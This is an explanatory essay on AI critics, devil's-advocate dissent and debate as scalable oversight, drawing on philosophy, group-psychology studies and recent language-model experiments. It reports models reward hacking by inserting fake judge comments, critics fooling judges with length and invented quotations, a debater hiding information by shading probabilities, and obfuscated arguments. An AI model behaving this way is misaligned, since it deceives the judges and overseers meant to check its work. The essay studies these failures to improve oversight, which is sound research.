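*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared critics on a much larger scale, with 37 models and nine sets of problems. It measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. For the selective checker, this gain is 92.3% minus 80%, or 12.3 points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of related models and most from checking those of models from other families. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their relatives, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. This fits the idea that similar models miss the same mistakes. However, a strong model's own answers contain fewer mistakes to catch, and those tend to be on hard problems. The other families'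 answers include many from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier for any model to catch. Lu and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their answers because they have already checked them while solving the problem.

Song's experiment avoids this difficulty by holding the work constant. The best critic from another company, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3%, not reliably better than the 28.6% Claude scored in a fresh conversation. The difference was clearer when reviews were paired. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 42.7%.

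Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same errors more often than expected by chance. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.31. Mistakes by the matching program could have raised or lowered this correlation.

The mixed pair's advantage also came partly from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer. Its review found 64 errors, whereas at least one of the two Claude reviews found no more than 37. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the least overlap with Claude but also found the fewest errors, so being different did not make its reviews especially useful.

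A critic with different knowledge can also raise different false objections. By a rough keyword count, the other models claimed in 136 of their 1,995 unmatched findings that some tool or feature didn't exist, probably because it was missing from their training data.

There are other reasons for caution. Song couldn't check the Claude reviews against the model's raw output, and dropped one set after finding most of its text in the script that had saved the results. Most of the Claude reviews in one set were in English, so the program, which looked for Korean keywords, may have missed some of their findings.

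More importantly, Claude had planted the errors deliberately, so it could presumably recognise at least some of them. Mistakes that a model makes unknowingly are more likely to be in its blind spots, where another model might have a larger advantage. But a model can recognise some of its unintended mistakes too. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 could tell its own broken patches from its working ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, so a critic doesn't need to be a different model to catch mistakes like those.

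## Does an opponent have to believe its own objections?

A developer with only one model can create an opponent by telling a second copy to argue against the work. The copy will find something to object to, even if it would have approved the work when asked neutrally. Philosophers worried about insincere opposition long before language models existed, and psychologists have since tested it on groups of people.

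### Mill and Peirce

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for sincere opponents in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who know only their own side of a question don't properly understand even that side. In his view, they need to hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from a teacher who rejects them.

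But Mill still saw a use for pretence. If an important truth has no opponents, he thought it "indispensable to imagine them" and to give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He regretted the loss of two older substitutes for real opponents, Socrates' cross-examinations and the formal disputations of the Middle Ages, and wanted teachers to find a new one.

In these passages, Mill is mainly concerned with true beliefs that nobody disputes any more and that people repeat after forgetting the reasons for them. An imaginary opponent can help people recover those reasons. Discovering that a belief is false is a different task, which Mill treats separately.

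The American philosopher Charles Peirce was more critical of pretence. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he attacked Descartes' method of beginning philosophy by doubting everything. He argued that we can't decide to doubt our deepest assumptions, because it doesn't occur to us that anyone could question them. The doubter therefore only pretends to doubt and ends up with the original beliefs. Peirce compared this to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole.

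Real doubt, for Peirce, needs a positive reason. One such reason is other people's disagreement: if "disciplined and candid minds" examine a theory carefully and refuse to accept it, its author should begin to doubt it. (Hildebrand argues that Peirce was already moving away from genuine doubt as a requirement in his later articles for *Popular Science Monthly*.)

Sincerity matters because a sincere rejection is evidence that an answer is faulty, even before anyone hears the reasons for it. In the earlier example, a rejection from the selective checker raised the chance of a fault from 20% to 63.6%. A critic that has to object to everything is like the indiscriminate objector, whose rejections left that chance at 20%.

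When a critic raises objections it may not believe, the judge has to rely entirely on the critic's reasons. Those reasons may still be excellent. If the judge can verify an objection, such as a claimed arithmetic error, it doesn't matter whether the critic believes it. The critic's sincerity matters most when the judge can't verify the objection.

### The same words from a role-player

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church eliminated the traditional position in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it heard instead from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that hearing from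 a sincere critic still improved the Church's scrutiny of the evidence, but one case can't show that.

Her experiments are better evidence. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and every participant initially favoured a low amount, under $150,000. The researchers had written all the messages participants received. In these messages, two group members agreed with the participant, and the third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high amount. As far as the participant knew, when B dissented, B was either giving a sincere opinion or playing a role at the experimenter's request. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

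Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced apparently sincere dissent wrote the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate leads people to convince themselves they were right all along. But she reports a comparison only with people who faced sincere dissent. Showing that a devil's advocate entrenches people's views would require a comparison with people who faced no dissent.

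A devil's advocate might do better if listeners knew she believed her own case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter always typed the same scripted comments. In one condition, she appeared to be giving her own opinion. In the other three, the experimenter had openly asked her to play devil's advocate, and participants either knew she agreed with the position she was arguing, knew she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought.

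Participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could. They produced more and better solutions after apparently sincere dissent than after any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy, whose results didn't differ from one another. The devil's advocate who believed her case typed the same words as the sincere dissenter, but the benefit disappeared because someone had asked her to argue it.

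However, neither experiment varied whether the opponent was actually sincere. In the first, the researchers wrote B's arguments in advance, and in the second, the dissenter worked for the researchers in every condition. The objections could be useful without anyone believing them, as long as the listeners thought someone did.

Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone playing a part, partly because they know they can't change that person's mind. She similarly says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. *Better Than Individuals?*, a later review by O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), also concludes that dissent should be authentic, but it isn't independent confirmation because Nemeth co-wrote it.

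Both experiments measured how people thought or how many good ideas they had, but not whether they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a check requires.

### Groups that really disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey formed some groups whose members really did disagree. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), they asked 201 employees and managers which of several alternatives they favoured, then put them in groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same alternative, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

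The researchers tested whether groups sought out information that supported the alternative they already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who face a real opponent feel less sure of themselves and are more willing to look at the case against their view. Peirce would have expected this result. But the 201 participants make up only 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations if the researchers divided them evenly.

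Real and assigned dissent may also work well together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to persist with a losing choice. Groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups that had real disagreement and also assigned one member to be devil's advocate persisted less. Perhaps having a devil's advocate makes it easier for people who already disagree to keep saying so.

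We can't tell from either study whether the groups got the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used a task with a right answer. Groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

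The researchers gave each student only part of this information, chosen to be misleading. On each student's sheet, the best candidate had three good attributes and three bad ones, while the others had four good and two bad. The students had to pool what they knew to find the best candidate. The researchers formed the groups according to which candidate each student preferred before the discussion.

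| Group | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, but none prefers the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one prefers the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member has all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when nobody in the group had preferred the best candidate at first. The groups with disagreement talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. This made them more likely to discuss the best candidate. The evidence that disagreement helps when everyone starts out wrong isn't very strong, though (p = 0.044). Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in 1985 and found none, possibly because most of their groups didn't disagree as intended.

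Mill thought that in the most common kind of dispute, each side has part of the truth. The experiment's task resembles that kind of dispute, and disagreement helped people bring out facts that the others lacked. But no one in the experiment played devil's advocate, so it can't show that assigned opposition would have done worse.

### Assigned opposition compared with none

Developers often have to choose between assigned opposition and none, and the evidence from human studies is more encouraging on that choice. Schweiger and colleagues found in 1986 that groups with assigned opposition made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't.

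Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that techniques such as devil's advocacy improve group decisions, but they point out that dissent may not be the reason. A devil's advocate also gives the discussion more structure, which could help even if the objections added little.

These findings mostly fit with Nemeth's, since sincere opposition can be better than assigned opposition and assigned opposition can still be better than none. Her claim that a devil's advocate entrenches people's original views is harder to reconcile with Schwenk's result, but people's views can become entrenched without their judgements getting worse. None of these experiments compared how often people reached the right answer under sincere and assigned opposition.

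### What could apply to a model acting as judge

Part of the human effect comes from how listeners regard someone they know is playing a role. This could also apply when a language model is the judge, since models learn from text written by people, who often discount what a paid advocate tells them. But the experiments with authorship labels had mixed results, so it's hard to predict how much labeling an opponent as a role-player would matter.

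Researchers could test this easily, because Nemeth's participants also saw their opponent's arguments only as text. They would show a judge the same objections to sound and faulty work, sometimes describing them as a reviewer's own opinion and sometimes as coming from a reviewer who had to object. Comparing how often the judge approved sound and faulty work in each case would show whether the description affected its ability to tell them apart.

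The effect may matter less for a judge than for an author. Nemeth's participants had already settled on a low award, so they had something to defend. An author reading criticism of its own work is in much the same position, but a judge that reads the work and the objections in a fresh conversation has no earlier answer to defend.

If known role-players turned out to be less effective, a developer might want to hide the assignment from the judge. Nemeth's group did something similar when it presented scripted arguments as sincere. But a judge that mistook an assigned objection for one from the selective checker would put the chance of a fault at 63.6% before considering the reasons, when it should still be 20%. This could make the judge reject a lot of sound work. The compensation case had no right answer, so this kind of mistake couldn't show up there.

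The other part of the human effect comes from dissenters bringing different information. This could help a model acting as judge even if the critic is insincere, but only if the critic knows something the others don't. Two copies of a model that read the same prompt are like members of a hiring group who all received the same misleading sheet. They could argue for a long time without learning anything new about the best candidate.

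Disagreement alone may not lead models to share their private information, even when that information is useful. Wan and colleagues found this when they told models to be stubborn.

### Whether models keep to an assigned side

Mill wanted sincere opponents partly because they do their utmost for their side, and Nemeth's scripts leave out this reason. If a model argues badly for positions it wouldn't choose, assigned opposition will be weaker no matter how the judge regards it. Some models don't even keep arguing for the side they were assigned.

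In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) examined TRUST, a system that uses several models to assess political statements. One model is a critical advocate, another is balanced, and a third is a charitable advocate that looks for the legitimate core of the statement. All three receive the results of a fact-check. Dietrich had Mistral Large, another language model, read each advocate's reasoning and classify the stance it took.

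Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the charitable role, but only 15 of its 150 texts were charitable by this measure. In nearly half of the 150, it argued against the statement. However, its instructions were to always put the fact-check before the role, so it was partly doing what they required.

Dietrich then added an instruction to look for a valid core, an understandable intention or a legitimate political context even when the facts contradicted the statement. With this instruction, Claude kept to the charitable role in 39% of its texts on English statements. Mistral Large, which Dietrich also tried in the role, did so in 67%.

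The advocates also scored the factual quality of each statement from −2 to +2. The table shows how often they kept to their roles at each score. A dash means the advocate gave no statement that score.

| Advocate's factual score | Claude, charitable | Mistral, charitable | Gemini 2.5 Flash, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | – | – | 100% |
| −1 | 0% | 31% | 78% |
| 0 | 51% | 58% | 0% (only 2 texts) |
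| +1 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| +2 | – | – | 0% |

The advocates mostly abandoned their roles when they thought the facts were against them. For example, one statement was that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view that Dietrich says mainstream economics supports. Gemini was supposed to criticise it but defended it in two of five attempts.

Dietrich's comparison does not support the claim that facts constrain the charitable role more than the critical one. It uses the rates at a score of −1, which were 0% for Claude in the charitable role and 78% for Gemini as the critic, but a score of −1 means the facts favour the critic. The fair comparison is with Gemini at +1, where its rate was also 0%.

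The pattern in the table may also be partly an artefact, because each advocate gave the factual score itself. A model that had found a charitable reading of a statement might have scored it higher for that reason. The comparison between Claude and Mistral has another problem, which is that Mistral Large was classifying its own texts when Dietrich tried it in the charitable role. He had chosen it as the classifier because it wasn't one of the advocates in the original system.

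### More confident on both sides

Models that do argue an assigned side may become more confident as the debate goes on. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models. Each side made three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one. The two sides' estimates should add up to about 100%, since only one can win.

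The models' average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher. When models debated identical copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told these models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

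The format might explain some of the overconfidence, because a model made each estimate after writing its own latest speech but before seeing its opponent's. It can't easily explain the rise, because the speeches a model had seen became more balanced over time. At the first estimate, it had seen one of its own and none of its opponent's, and by the last it had seen three of its own and two of its opponent's.

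In another version, identical copies could see each other's estimates of their chances of winning, but the average estimate still rose, from 63.5% to 74.2%. Learning that an equally capable opponent also expects to win should make a debater less sure, much as Peirce thought other people's disagreement should weaken our confidence in our own beliefs.

These figures measure how confident models were of winning, not whether they believed what they were arguing. A lawyer can expect to win a case even if she would rule against her own client. Still, people can come to believe a position they were assigned to argue. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) reports two studies in which people who argued for a view they didn't hold persuaded themselves more when it was a minority view than when it was the majority view.

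If models do this too, a critic that has spent several rounds defending its objections won't give a reliable answer when asked whether it believes them. It would be safer to ask a fresh copy a neutral question about the work. Either way, a critic's confidence after a debate is poor evidence that its objection is right.

### Is dropping a false position a failure?

Whether an advocate should abandon a position that the facts contradict depends on how the rest of the system uses what it writes. TRUST combines its advocates' assessments into a single score and assumes they come from three perspectives. If the charitable advocate switches sides, the system gets two critical assessments and may treat them as independent agreement. Similarly, the judge in a debate needs to hear the best case for each answer, though this may not make the judge more accurate.

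If someone reads the text as the model's own opinion, abandoning a false position is the honest thing to do. For example, a model told to criticise correct code may have only invented objections to offer. If it instead reports that it found nothing wrong, it fails as an opponent but gives the developer a useful verdict.

But Claude gave up the charitable role more often than honesty required. A charitable advocate can say that a politician's figures are wrong and then explain the legitimate concern behind them, which is what the revised instructions required.

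Claude's choices also seem to depend on more than the facts. It kept to the charitable role on about half of the English statements about measurable outcomes or contested evidence, but on only 18% of those about ideologically charged policies, where disagreement is more about values and harder to settle with facts. Dietrich suggests that Claude may have strong prior views on American political topics. If so, some of its apparent honesty could be political bias.

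There is also some evidence that the facts mattered. Dietrich replaced the fact-checker with one that found an average of 2.5 contradictions per German statement instead of 1.3. Claude then kept to the charitable role 33% of the time on those statements, down from 48%. The change made no reliable difference on the English statements.

A developer can get both opposition and an honest verdict by asking for them separately. One copy of the model makes the strongest argument it can against the work, and a fresh copy, with no instruction to take a side, decides whether the argument holds. The second copy should also see the work itself, so that it can check the argument against the work.

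Suppose the second copy upholds 80% of the objections to faulty work and 20% of the objections to sound work. If 20% of the work is faulty, the chance of a fault rises to 50% when the copy upholds an objection and falls to about 6% when it dismisses one. But if the copy upholds objections to sound and faulty work at the same rate, adding it uses more compute without helping to identify faults.

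## Does a debate between opposed models help a judge find the truth?

An objection that a model was assigned to make is weak evidence by itself, so it helps a judge only if the judge can check it. Debate is a procedure for narrowing a dispute to something small enough to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their version, which is a zero-sum game, the models take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks a winner.

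Neither debater has to be sincere, because a debater earns the same reward for exposing a false claim whether or not it believes the alternative. Lying is risky because the opponent gains by pointing out the lie. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both sides, and the judge can reward it without knowing the answer in advance.

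In a first test, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them.

### Checking one disputed step

Suppose a model claims that a company's 1,024 invoices add up to $510,000, its opponent disagrees, and the judge has time to read only one invoice. The first model has to state the total for each half of the invoices, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to $510,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong. The opponent picks a half to dispute, the first model splits it again, and so on. After ten splits they are arguing about a single invoice, which the judge reads.

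If the original total was right, the first model can give true figures at every level, and the opponent will lose no matter which invoice it disputes. If the total was wrong, the first model has to give a false figure at every level, and an opponent that knows the invoices can trace the error to a single invoice. The judge decides by checking ten additions and one invoice, and the result doesn't depend on what either model believes.

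In a theoretical analysis of debate, Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a computer that can solve only problems in the class P, which take a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They showed that with two perfect debaters, this judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that limits a computer's memory but not its time. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than P.

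Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the condition for an answer y to a question x as

∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ ∀c₄ … v(x, y, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, …) = true

Here v is the judge's final check and the c's are the debaters' statements. In words, the first debater can open with a statement c₁ that leaves it an answer c₃ to any reply from the opponent, and so on until the judge accepts y. It has such a winning strategy only if y is correct.

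The result doesn't guarantee that training will find this strategy. Lechner and colleagues point out that real debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides, so they have to learn it from verdicts. The result also holds only if the judge never gets the final check wrong. For any number d greater than 1, they construct learning problems in which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels eventually add only about k mistakes. These problems are worst cases built for a proof, so wrong verdicts may do less damage in typical training.

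The original result also allows the honest debater unlimited computing power. In the "doubly-efficient debate" of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation. One version allows for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. The first debater states the probability of each step's outcome, the opponent can stop the debate at any step it disputes, and the judge estimates the disputed probability by sampling. With the constants in the proof, one disputed step could require tens of millions of human judgements, even when small errors in earlier steps don't grow, so the proven method is impractical as written.

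*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can convey information about an unrelated matter by slightly shading the probabilities it reports, without endangering its win. The amount conveyed can grow with the number of rounds. A human judge might face something similar if a debater won an honest argument about a budget using only examples that made one supplier look bad.

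### Consultancy and the early experiments

Researchers usually test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens the judge's position in consultancy to that of anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. In the standard experiment, however, researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it will be right only half the time.

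The early experiments used questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only what they quoted from it. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results from longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to quote. Debate didn't show the same benefit when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

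Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models. Model judges were right 76% of the time after debates, compared with 48% without help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

Since these judges couldn't read the story, part of the benefit may have come from the quotations rather than from the argument about them. Debate's advantage shrank in experiments where the judge could see the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, but when no text was hidden from the judge, it didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

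These results all came from models that had not been trained to debate. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Judges did not become more accurate when the researchers trained a lone consultant to be persuasive. This is good evidence that the opponent matters, though the judge again could not see the text.

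### A critic that chooses its own side

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages that earlier experiments had given debate. The judge could see the whole problem, and the consultant defended an answer it had produced. In each test, a strong model attempted a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires working out a rule from example grids. In the consultancy condition, the model then argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a copy of the model also read the solution, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its verdict. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

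The gains below are in macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
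| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Macro-F1 can also rise just because a lenient judge starts approving fewer solutions, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' post about the study. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores about 0.40 when it approves 90% of them and 0.50 when it approves half. But the judges in the three pairs that improved did get better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, since they approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected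 about as many right ones as before.

In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. One programming problem in *When does debate help a weak judge?* asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed code ruled out only values of s below n, and the judge approved it after retracing the sample cases. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2n − 1. With three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 5, so the code would wrongly accept a request for 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the code.

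In another problem, the critic correctly said that the code failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection by citing a special case for 0 that the code didn't contain.

Five pairs are too few to separate the two conditions. Both conditions held in the three most capable pairs and neither held in the other two, so general ability could explain the whole pattern.

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On code, judges still did better with debate than when a second consultant replaced the critic.

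The reader also objected that the setup was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The critic was free to agree with the solution, so its disagreement was sincere. The study provides evidence for consulting a more accurate critic that gives its own verdict, but little about whether forcing the critic to oppose the solution would help.

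It also shows a limit of Young's theorem, under which debate between two copies of a model has no benefit. The theorem assumes a perfect judge. When the judge is weaker than both copies, the critic can help the judge by pointing out something the author could have noticed too.

### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to argue for a true statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic and another to argue for a false one. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. By design, about half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

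| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people). But these people started below 50%, so even a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. With only 92 people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

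Combining people's answers worked better. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

The paper's title overstates the failure of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and most of the others were already right so often that a debate had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed the models to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, slightly above the human result, and GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9%.

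Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when its instructions gave it a mistaken belief. But a model that keeps such a belief may just be following its instructions, which makes it a poor stand-in for a person who has to give up a belief of their own.

### Training models to win

Debate's supporters mainly want to use it for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it on competition mathematics. They trained one Gemini model both to write solutions and to criticise them, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The writer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

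When they trained the author without a critic, it began reward hacking, meaning it earned rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or critic into its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on the right answers. The peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, but accuracy stayed near it. This matters because developers who don't have the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

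The critic's own behaviour was less encouraging. In some runs, its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only significant flaws. It often conceded early in training, but the reward made it an assigned opponent regardless of the prompt. By the end, it rarely conceded and had learned the same nitpicking as a critic told to attack.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers penalised critiques longer than a set limit of between 50 and 150 words. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training made the author more accurate but the critic won by making spurious objections.

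With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the author reply improved the judge's verdicts and brought the author's accuracy close to what it had been with the better judge. So rebuttals can help in training with a weak judge, even though they made no difference to the verdicts in Elasky's experiment.

### Rhetoric and prior beliefs

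Rewarding a debater for convincing the judge rewards persuasion, which may or may not favour the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a persuasive style could shift human verdicts. They generated debates about who had committed the crime in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's later speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or early repetition of a favourable point. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Across 369 people, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side.

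The real effect could be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates where the rewriting changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also manipulated only one side at a time. If training teaches both debaters the same tricks, the advantage may mostly cancel out, although rhetoric could still decide close cases.

The best reply comes from Khan and Arnesen, who found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at persuading or winning. More persuasive debate can therefore help a judge find the truth, at least when the judge can verify quotations from a text. Kenton's critics show that this isn't guaranteed when the judge is easy to fool.

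The judge's own beliefs can also make the truth harder to find. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and had them research the answers online. People grew more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, an older model was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it before answering were right 69% of the time, and people who also read its arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time. Reading both sides may have helped a little, but people could have done about as well by accepting the model's answers.

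Neither experiment tested a full debate with rebuttals. Developers can also reduce this bias by not telling the judge which answer the model prefers. Michael's judges started with no strong opinion, so their results can't show how debate works on people who have one. Carro's study is more relevant here. It suggests that some people with mistaken beliefs do change their minds, but it doesn't show how many did so because of the better argument.

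### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the invoice example, the honest opponent could always find the false figure because it knew every invoice. In a more complicated dispute, it may know that a conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. A dishonest debater can exploit this with what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also raises the possibility that both sides' best arguments will be too complex for the judge, leaving the debate in a stalemate.

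Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then has to choose one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the process repeats with that claim.

So the estimator doesn't have to find the hidden flaw. It can slightly lower its confidence in many steps, and a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is either can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the arguments are stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the estimates for the smaller claims can't change the conclusion much.

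An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be true shows why this assumption matters. The conclusion has about a 90% chance of being true if each step has a 99.9% chance, but about a 37% chance if each step has a 99% chance. The dispute then depends on a difference of less than one percentage point in each step, which the debaters may be unable to measure.

An honest prover therefore needs an argument that can survive small errors, such as one with several independent lines of evidence for its conclusion. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments. Some correct mathematical proofs may not survive small errors, since one false step can ruin a proof.

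### Cooperation instead of opposition

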